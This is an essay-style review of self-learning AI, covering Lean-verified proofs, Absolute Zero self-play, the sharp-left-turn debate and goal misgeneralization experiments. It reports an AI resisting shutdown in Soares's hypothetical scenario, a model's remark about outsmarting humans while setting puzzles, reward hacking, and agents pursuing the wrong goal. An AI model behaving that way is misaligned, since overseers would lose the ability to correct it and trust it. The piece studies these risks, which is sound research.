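Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean can therefore check proofs automatically, much as the rules of chess determine who won a game. A model can propose thousands of proofs, Lean can reject the faulty ones, and training can reinforce whatever produced the valid ones. Byrnes noted in early 2025 that several groups were building such systems. He wrote that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture, but implied that the field was moving so fast that this might already be out of date.

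AI had made the remark out of date in less than two years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Claude's developer Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, so this limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

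The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. It is hard to see how people could have done this by hand. If each item had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there would be a 77% chance of at least one error.

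Lean cannot determine whether a theorem is the one mathematicians care about, so the Lean and Mathlib communities checked this separately. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People still had to specify the goal, but here it was short enough for experts to read and agree on. In most other fields, specifying the goal is a large part of the problem.

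The proof fits Byrnes's scheme fairly well. Claude and Alpöge generated ideas, Lean rejected invalid steps, and the results accumulated in a library where later files could build on earlier ones. That library is lasting knowledge even if Claude's weights never changed, because any later model can import it. People can use it too, although they cannot yet understand much of it by reading it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide takes 265 pages to reduce the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

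Much more has been published about how people checked the proof than about how Claude became able to find it. The published accounts don't show how much of Claude's training used proofs that Lean had checked, or whether anyone updated its weights during the project. The working process is clearer for a partial result from August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that the run took a day and a half and used 31 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), with Claude coordinating about 60 subagents. An earlier run had failed, and staff had encouraged the model to "believe in yourself". Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

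These accounts describe a model working hard on one problem, but they don't show that the work made it permanently better at mathematics. Alpöge's part in the November proof also makes it doubtful that the model worked "autonomously". The proof is excellent evidence that a model can help discover something far beyond its training data when a reliable checker is available. It is much weaker evidence of self-learning, because the model may have done its learning beforehand, in ordinary training.

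### Absolute Zero

The weights definitely changed in a smaller system, described in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A single language model wrote programming puzzles and solved them, and a Python interpreter checked the answers.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. To create either of the first two kinds, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system discards programs that crash, give different results when run twice, or use a software package from a list of those that could damage the computer.

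The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for setting a puzzle depends on r, the share of its own attempts at the puzzle that succeed:

reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

The model gets a reward of 0.5 for setting a puzzle that it solves half the time, and 0.9 for one that it solves a tenth of the time. Impossible puzzles earn nothing, so the model does best by setting puzzles that it can only just solve. As it improves, old puzzles stop earning rewards and it has to invent harder ones. Training started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

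The "zero" in the name means that people wrote none of the puzzles, though the models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code in pretraining. The main comparison used models with 7 billion weights, and the one that specialised in code did best. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size, trained on 57,000 examples chosen by people, scored 48.6. The code model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its self-play used only code. Models trained on coding problems chosen by people gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. A code model twice the size improved more, from 40.1 to 53.3 overall.

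The model may have gained little from learning to set puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues trained a related model to solve puzzles without training it to set them, its average score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on many puzzles with reliable answers. A version based on Meta's Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points the same model gained from training on human-chosen problems.

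While designing a deliberately confusing puzzle, the Llama version wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment", reported several such cases, and concluded that systems of this kind still need oversight. The instructions had asked for a puzzle difficult enough for an IQ test, and the reward was higher for puzzles that the solver usually failed, so the remark partly describes the assignment. A single odd sentence is also poor evidence of a lasting aim. The remark does show a limit of the checker, because Python can establish whether an answer is right, but the reward did not depend on what the model wrote about people while working.

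Effective Altruism Forum user alapmi pointed out a more general problem, that the agent now generates its own tasks. The cleaning robot's developers could raise p, the share of episodes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, but a model that sets its own tasks has partial control over p. The Absolute Zero reward doesn't encourage the model to choose tasks that would reveal a bad goal.

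### Whether a model can copy the ability to learn

AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero models learned because a training procedure kept changing their weights. Language models in ordinary use usually have fixed weights, but they have imitated the writing of people who were learning, so they might have picked up the ability to learn. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation cannot give them this ability, at least in the sense that AlphaZero has it.

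Byrnes imagines a network trained to predict the next move of a simple program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The network's developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the network to copy what it has seen, but not to keep improving until it plays better than the program ever did. The program improved by repeatedly changing its weights. With its own weights frozen, the network would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. With unlimited computing power, it could search every possible learning algorithm for the one that matched, but a real network can perform only the calculations its design allows. Byrnes argues that, in practice, finding out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps requires running it.

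Byrnes does not think longer notes would solve the problem. If developers trained a language model only on text without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or ideas derived from it, and then gave it a textbook on the subject, nearly every sentence would rely on concepts the model lacked. It would have to interpret the book again for each word it produced, with the same weights and a limited number of processing steps. A student changes as she reads, so a page that baffled her in the first week may be easy by the tenth. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the book, but nobody has run the experiment.

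One commenter replied that written reasoning gets around the limit on processing steps. A model could work out one concept, write an explanation suited to itself and use it to reach the next concept. Reinforcement learning could train it to write helpful explanations. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. Its training runs lasted 50 choices, but it reportedly kept learning up to the 100th. This is a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim, but the rule needs little more than a running tally for each machine, which is very different from developing a new science.

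The earlier examples of learning, by the robot hand and by GPT-6 Astra, do not refute Byrnes either. He accepts that a model with fixed weights can learn a little, and working out the rules of one game may be no more than that. His argument would matter more in practice if developers had to leave the weights fixed.

In the most practical reply to Byrnes, a respondent agrees that learning within the text a model is working on is probably not enough, but suspects that small modifications would be. Developers could let a model reason at length, turn the useful results into training examples, fine-tune the model on them (train it a little further) and repeat. Byrnes accepts that this would be real continual learning, because the weights change, but doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to invent useful new concepts and absorb them. When someone pointed to a recent system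 that seemed to make progress of this sort in mathematics, he answered that it had relied on the proof checker Lean.

AlphaZero is relevant to this disagreement because it learns by distilling its own output. It searches through possible moves, then trains its network to reach the same conclusions more quickly. This took it from random moves to superhuman chess, so a system can improve by learning from what it has produced itself. But its training formula also includes z, the result of the game under the rules, and the search uses the same rules to score any finished games it reaches. Without those results, the network would be learning only from its own estimates. Repeated fine-tuning is therefore most likely to succeed where something else can provide a result like z.

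### Where there is no checker

Besides business and moral philosophy, Byrnes counts economics, military strategy and law among the subjects that have no perfect checker. Some are harder to check than others. A business strategy has a result, but it may take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, and nobody can run the same company 44 million times. In law, a court eventually decides the case, but it can decide wrongly. In ethics, it is hard to say what event would count as the result.

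Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that these subjects have barely advanced in fifty years, which would suggest that discernment is worth little without evidence. He thinks there is some truth in this but that it goes too far. In every science, some researchers have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own neuroscience work, he also finds that the data he needs often already exists in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

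A person or another model can judge each idea in place of a checker, but a system that generates ideas in bulk will find the judge's mistakes. Even a judge that wrongly accepts only one bad legal argument in a thousand, which would be impressive for a human reader, will probably accept some from a system that produces several thousand. If the system then accumulates what the judge accepts, later arguments may depend on the bad ones. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including arguments that exploit the judge's errors. This is partly why Zhao and colleagues chose Python over a learned judge.

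Alternatively, the model could rely on its own discernment, as people do. Byrnes does not deny that language models have some. In business or war, a model with poor judgement would eventually lose money or battles, and it could learn from the losses. But in ethics, it would have to judge new ideas largely by the ones it already held. If its developers then fine-tuned it on its conclusions, they would build those conclusions into its weights with no equivalent of z to show which were mistaken.

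## Humans in a world unlike the one they evolved in

People have long been learning without a checker for their values. Humans living in Africa about 100,000 years ago had brains much like today's, and their descendants invented cities, contraceptive pills and rockets without needing new ones. Both sides of the debate about self-learning AI use this example more than any other, but they disagree about whether human values survived the change in environment.

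### The sharp left turn

An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the number of copies of its genes that reach the next generation, through its own offspring and through relatives it has helped. Natural selection makes genes that raise this number more common, but it did not give people a desire to raise it. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their world these urges usually led to surviving children. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares points out that people did not start pursuing fitness once they were clever enough to understand it, and instead invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

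Wanting sex and wanting descendants, like the cleaning robot's two goals, led to much the same behaviour until contraception separated them. Yudkowsky's explanation in *AGI Ruin*, which Byrnes quotes, is that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions but not at goals that merely fitted the old environment. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink goes hungry and changes his mind, but a couple who use contraception get what they wanted, so nothing prompts them to want something else. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

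*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* compares two inherited traits that no longer work as they evolved to. A surge of adrenaline helps someone facing a tiger but hinders someone sitting a maths test. Pupils know this and try to stay calm because they want to pass. The sex drive also leads to less reproduction than it used to, but few people feel any need to correct this.

Soares compares good reasoning to a well that a system tends to slide further into once it begins to learn, because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think and plan. The system could use that reasoning for any goal, and no similar well draws it towards the goals people intended. Soares calls the slide a "sharp left turn". The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines this as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains during training while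 its earlier alignment does not.

To show how this might look inside a company, Soares invents a team called OpenMind. It trains an AI in many video games and finds that it follows goals described in English. The AI lets designated "operator" characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and gives good answers to moral dilemmas. The team decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond the games, and it starts trying to avoid being shut down. Soares expects wrong values to go uncorrected, and he also expects pressure against the good habits, since a system with almost any goal can pursue it better if nobody turns it off.

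### Pope's case against the analogy

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason that AI developers have no cause to reproduce. In most animals, whatever an individual learns dies with it, and only genes carry information forward. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning survived. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes.

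On this account, human progress suddenly sped up when culture removed a bottleneck. AI developers don't have this bottleneck, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model and don't delete billions of learning steps for every one they keep. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from its cars exploding.

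He separately objects to the usual story about values, which treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as deployment. Nobody alive today trained in the ancestral world. A child born in a city starts with a fresh brain and learns from the rewards of city life. Ancient and modern people are therefore the results of two training runs in different environments. The differences between them do not show what happens when a system trained in one environment moves to another.

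This objection is strong if an AI stops learning at release, but weaker for self-learning AI. If a reward signal keeps shaping the system while people use it, deployment is itself a training run in an environment its developers did not design, which is close to Pope's own description of a modern childhood. The match isn't exact, because the AI would bring what it learned in its first environment, while the child brings only genes.

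According to Pope, developers who wanted to repeat evolution's result would have to build an inner learner whose training signal contained no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks this would be a terrible plan even for someone who cared only about capability. In one experimental method with an inner and an outer loop, the inner loop used only 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer loop, and researchers later got nearly the same performance after removing most of the inner loop.

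Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that a historical case can still be evidence even when we can explain it. Otherwise, people would have to discard most arguments from comparable cases. One of Pope's readers added that humans made a second jump long after culture began, when farming societies pulled far ahead of other groups. Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain that jump, though larger populations and eventually writing would have let each generation pass on more knowledge.

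His argument is strongest against the "sharp" in "sharp left turn", because it gives good reasons to doubt that AI will repeat the timing of human progress. It is weaker against the claim that the world corrects beliefs but not goals, which Yudkowsky could make without mentioning evolution.

### Fitness and what people want

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares complains that people keep conflating two claims, the more modest of which is that humans trade fitness off against other things they value. To test this claim, he asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculated more efficiently where to find food and safety. He also asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that spread your genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept both.

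Soares makes the stronger claim that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be very good. People love their children, which looks close to caring about fitness, but most would still love a child who somehow swapped DNA for silicon. He expects small mismatches like this to grow as a system gains power, because the best outcomes by two similar standards can be very different.

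Jacob Cannell thinks this misreads the human record. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he proposes judging evolution by how many copies of human genes exist. He estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher on this measure than a typical great ape species. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, puts humans and their livestock at more than 96% of all mammalian biomass, although that figure reflects human control over other animals as well as human reproduction. Cannell accepts that many individuals have no children, but he thinks this does not matter because selection works on populations, and a population can do well while most of its members fail.

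He adds that if intelligence usually broke alignment, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing. They have found none. This is weak evidence, because they have also found no other species that built a technological civilization and kept reproducing. The lack of ruins may only mean that species which build such civilizations are rare.

A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring, while each copy slightly reduces everyone's offspring, will spread through the species even if it drives the species to extinction. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans do well on any reasonable measure.

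TekhneMakre made a better objection when the two continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). People with almost any goals would want technology because it gives them power, and a powerful species will tend to be numerous for a while, so the size of the human population is little evidence of what humans want. What people do when they have a free choice is better evidence, and very few men try to donate as much sperm as they can.

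Katja Grace's argument has the same difficulty. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), she defines natural selection broadly, as a process that favours whatever tends to exist and go on existing. By that standard, a species that might spread to other galaxies is doing astonishingly well, even though its urges developed for a very different life. One reader replied that survival and expansion are useful for nearly every goal, so it is unsurprising that humans pursue them. The reader would be much more optimistic about AI if people needed it to pursue only something it would find useful anyway, but human welfare probably does not qualify.

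In the dialogue with TekhneMakre, Cannell accepts that the comparison with a whole species fails if a single AGI suddenly takes over the world, which would be like one medieval person seizing power by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and says this would still mean a high risk of doom.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

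In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala questions an assumption both camps share. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants lighter ones. Of the copies of one gene in the population, 60% are a "light" version and the rest are a "dark" version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 mixed moths and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light version's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

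The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures measure only how strong that selection was. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England, dark moths replaced light ones as soot blackened the cities, and the light ones came back when the air cleared. Selection favoured dark colouring and later light colouring, and "fitness" described both. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports him on the terminology, arguing that each of the four definitions of fitness it examines can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection.

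Sotala thinks people mostly still pursue the things selection favoured, which is the fair test if fitness was never the target. People want sex, but they also want to have children and protect them. They have always weighed these desires against others. Long before modern contraception, parents limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Modern contraception may have returned rich societies to something like the forager pattern. Sotala sees this as weak evidence that an AI would keep pursuing what its training selected for, especially since developers can keep their selection criterion fixed, unlike a changing environment.

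His history weakens the popular version of the story, in which condoms suddenly broke a link that had always held. It gives less support to his conclusion about AI. A system that keeps pursuing what its training rewarded is reassuring only if the training rewarded the right thing. The simulated claw that hid the ball from the camera was doing what its training rewarded. The developers' criterion may also be less steady than it seems, because a fixed reward rule can favour different behaviour once a system finds new ways to satisfy it.

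### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge goes further than the others and reverses Yudkowsky's slogan in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Millidge began from a remark that the reward model usually generalizes better than the chatbot.

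Millidge thinks this is what we should expect, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof tends to be easier than finding one. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger network, and they work without much effort from their developers. An AI can also assume an outcome is bad when it is unsure, whereas someone pursuing a difficult goal can't get far by avoiding everything uncertain. Since people write constantly about what they value, a language model should learn human values with almost no extra work as it learns about the world.

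Byrnes points out that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody can do yet.

Millidge also cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting in the world is the hard part. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that this evidence is weaker now than it was in 2024. The rest of his case is strong, but it is mainly about whether an AI can recognise what people value, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what it will pursue. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an AI that learns from reward without planning. He also warns that a powerful system trained to satisfy a weaker reward model may find that model's mistakes.

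### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he replaces it with a story about Ev, a clever but not all-knowing demigod who sets out 100,000 years ago to design humans who will be good at passing on their genes.

Ev designs a brain that can learn throughout life. To guide its learning, she adds innate drives, which work like a reward function. For example, injury hurts, and sugar tastes good to a hungry person. She tests her humans in Africa, adjusts the design and finds that they behave much as she hoped. Then she leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

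In this story, Ev corresponds to AI programmers, a human's learning to an AI's training, and an adult to a trained AI that continues to learn. This mapping avoids the problems Pope raised, since Ev designs the reward function intelligently rather than running a blind search over billions of lives. His point about separate training runs still has some force, because the people Ev finds on her return are new learners, raised in a world that earlier learners changed, rather than the people she tested.

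If a designer had given humans their drives and came back to see them today, many things would surprise her. Some people care deeply about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take Ozempic to change their appetite or Adderall to change their attention. She gave them a taste for sugar for the foods of ancient Africa, and they have since invented ice cream. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, and some of them now explore imaginary landscapes while sitting indoors.

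Byrnes sees these surprises as part of a pattern: given time and technology, people tend to invent things that satisfy innate drives more directly, so culture drifts towards reward hacking. Individuals often resist; Byrnes, for example, says he has no wish to take cocaine. So far, technology has done less to bypass the social drives behind friendship and morality, but he worries that artificial companions will change that. An AI with human-like social drives might find its own ways to bypass those drives.

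Ev failed to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake. If people wanted it, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Her tests in ancient Africa would not have revealed the problem, because people there behaved well by her standard even though none of them had heard of genetic fitness. The missing desire mattered much more once people could reshape their world.

Byrnes declines to say whether Ev should be pleased with how humans turned out, because she is fictional and readers can give her any goal they like. Most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady, yet humans are numerous and might settle the galaxy. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had meant by "genes". The useful part of the story for an AI programmer is that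 Ev understood her design in full and still could not predict what it would lead people to want.

### Self-generated shift

Byrnes imagines that Ev has also designed wasps, trees and many other organisms, and that she checks on each after 5,000 generations. They sometimes surprise her too, usually because the climate has changed or a new species has arrived. Less often, the organisms have caused the change themselves, as when burrowing animals slowly alter the soil they live in. Humans have changed their own environment faster and more wildly than anything else she has made.

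Ice cream shows how such a shift builds up:

1. People work out how to refine sugar and keep food cold.
2. This gives them an option that no human had when Ev set their drives.
3. The drive for sweetness responds to the new option, although Ev never considered it.
4. People's choices change the shops, farms and habits around them, and the next generation starts inventing from there.

People's skills survive each round because their method of learning does not depend on the subject. Much the same approach works in seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology, since experiments reveal mistakes in both. Experiments can also show what ice cream does to the body, but not whether Ev would have approved of it. Even if they could, most people would not change their diet to suit her.

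None of this required better brains. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes distinguishes this process from AI systems building improved AI systems, which would be more like early humans breeding cleverer children. The process also continues after a species has discovered science. Byrnes expects that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked when she returned.

He guesses that AI will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, to move from little open-ended learning to a great deal of it. That would give people some warning, though he expects them to waste it.

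### Three grounds for optimism

Unlike Ev, AI developers can test a system thoroughly before release, look inside it, and watch it afterwards. Byrnes supports testing but doubts that it can give high confidence. He says he has seen a vast amount of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. Supervision after release seems more promising to him, because people can watch an AI closely, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years. He considers three versions of the optimistic case.

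In the first arrangement, people stay involved at every step of the AI's learning. When the human and the AI discover a new option together, the human can say what she thinks of it. Byrnes is happy with this arrangement, but he thinks it existed in early 2025 because models could not yet do open-ended learning without people. He also sees a contradiction in plans to have AI take over alignment research entirely, because an AI able to do that would already have the kind of independence that the research was meant to make safe.

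Staying involved may also help little if people cannot follow the work. Lean could check the Riemann hypothesis proof for them. But if an AI wrote a business plan as long as that proof, its owners could be present throughout and still not know what they were approving.

The second version lets the AI learn independently and relies on its good motives lasting. An AI working on protein design would apply its creativity to proteins, not to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks how anyone would ensure this. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires an AI to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is unsure whether that is true and would want to know how the particular AI worked. He thinks this part of the problem is neither fine by default nor hopeless.

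Byrnes also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses although, in his view, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. An AI that did only what they asked would help with the research. To try to talk them out of it, the AI would need good judgement of its own, which it could not get simply by copying their preferences. Several readers were more hopeful, and one suggested that a person with a powerful AI could ask it how to prevent catastrophes. Byrnes answered that rich people and research agencies already employ clever assistants, but almost none ask them that question.

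Optimists can also argue that developers will do better than Ev by making the intended goal an explicit part of what the AI wants. One proposal is to find the AI's learned concept of human flourishing and set its motivation system to value whatever activates that concept. This would avoid Ev's main failure, because the AI would want the intended thing itself rather than substitutes for it. Byrnes says only that such plans are not certain to cause human extinction. The concept would have to keep its meaning through endless new ideas and options, including the AI's new ideas about itself. Human history offers no precedent for this, because Ev gave people drives but never fixed a learned concept as a permanent goal.

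### Endorsing the process

Byrnes mentions a fourth possibility, which he calls a cop-out. If nobody can predict where open-ended learning will lead, people could decide to approve of the process and accept whatever results. Most people already do this with their children. They are content to leave the future to each new generation, which grows up with new ideas and makes choices that its grandparents would not have expected.

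For AI, this would mean building systems with social and moral drives that people are happy with, probably similar to human ones. "Good" would then mean whatever those systems wanted after learning and reflection. Some researchers would add a simulated upbringing. Byrnes doesn't think the usual ways of training AI would produce such drives by default, so developers would have to aim for them.

The comparison with children makes this option more attractive, but it relies on conditions that may not hold for an AI. Children inherit their parents' drives and live alongside their parents for decades, and no generation is much more capable than the one before. The hard part then becomes choosing the drives, which is where Ev went wrong. If artificial companions can undermine human friendship, an AI with human-like social drives could have the same weakness and far more power to exploit it.

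### Facts, analogies and supervision

Much of the argument about evolution could be settled without changing anyone's forecast about AI. Some of it is about how to describe the past, such as whether a new molecule would count as "genes" and whether selection's success should be judged by the individual or the species. In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre eventually concluded that it makes little sense to say evolution has a goal, because it does not plan. That weakens the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, but it leaves open whether a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. TekhneMakre still thinks human evolution is an example of this.

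Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could help settle some of them. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and predicts that no advance would ruin any of the techniques. He suggests choosing a pair at random and measuring how much they interfere. This is a good test of whether alignment survives ordinary engineering progress, but the advances on his list are things like faster training and better use of memory, and none of them lets a model keep learning by itself. Researchers could also measure whether a reward model stays accurate when a stronger system searches for its mistakes, which would bear directly on Millidge's claim.

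The sharp left turn itself is harder to test in advance. Soares expects models to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, which is also what an optimist would expect. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, although he can't yet specify the thresholds.

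The remaining disagreement depends on how closely people will supervise the learner. Millidge and Pope mostly consider systems that people continue to correct, while Byrnes considers systems that have moved beyond that. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the danger grows with the "slack" between corrections, meaning how far a system can develop before anyone adjusts it. Byrnes agreed that sharp-left-turn problems would disappear if people continually realigned an AI whose powers and ways of thinking matched theirs at every step, but he called that assumption dubious. Whether it holds will depend partly on what developers choose to do, which can't be determined from evolution or Ev.

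Pope is also more cautious about models that repeatedly refine their own training data. He thinks this could make AI progress very fast, and he considers it riskier than having models improve the design of other models, because "strange feedback loops" could draw an AI away from human-compatible values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, since training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He is less confident about the longer-term effects of training later models on what earlier ones wrote.

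## Game agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with one condition changed, but they can train a small game agent, move one object in its world and see whether its skill or its goal fails. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published what they describe as the first demonstrations of agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known uses a video game called CoinRun, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains goal misgeneralization with it.

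### CoinRun

The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random place.

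The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck on the way, and the researchers counted those failures separately.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes also pressing up or down, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. As another check, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) made the coin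 invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in testing. Randomizing its position in more levels reduced the misses further. In the cleaning robot's terms, the 2% change raised p from zero to about 0.02. The original levels already varied in layout and monsters, but that variation did not help because the coin was always at the end of the level.

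It is hard to predict how much variety of the right kind is enough. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese over larger and larger areas around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

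### Criteria for a failure of goal

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for their examples. The system must behave well in training and badly in the new setting. It must visibly keep its skills in the new setting. It must also perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly there, so that an observer can reasonably call that task its goal. Their formal definition adds that the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to perform that task.

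One of their agents, which nobody had designed to fail, shows why the conditions matter. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. It could observe the penalties, but it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

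Langosco and colleagues proposed a mathematical test for goal misgeneralization. It compares how probable a behaviour would be from an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. If the first probability is higher and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. They tried the test on scripted paths through a small grid. A path that always led to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered until it found a memorised route had a 7% probability of coming from an agent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

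### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic could object that a network which runs to the right doesn't want anything. Shah and colleagues largely concede this, since their definition doesn't require the system to contain a representation of its goal or a "desire" to pursue it. "Goal" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in what the system does.

The shorthand fits CoinRun rather badly. The crude program did nearly as well as the trained agent, and few people would say that program had a goal. Langosco and colleagues also tested their agent on levels with an end wall that it could walk through. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was not trying to reach the wall either. Like AlphaZero's network, the agent's network predicted how well things would go. This prediction was highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference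 to the prediction. One part of the system had learned "go right" and another "be at the wall", which makes it hard to name a single goal for the whole.

Maze agents are a better case because a fixed habit will not get an agent to the same kind of place in a new maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

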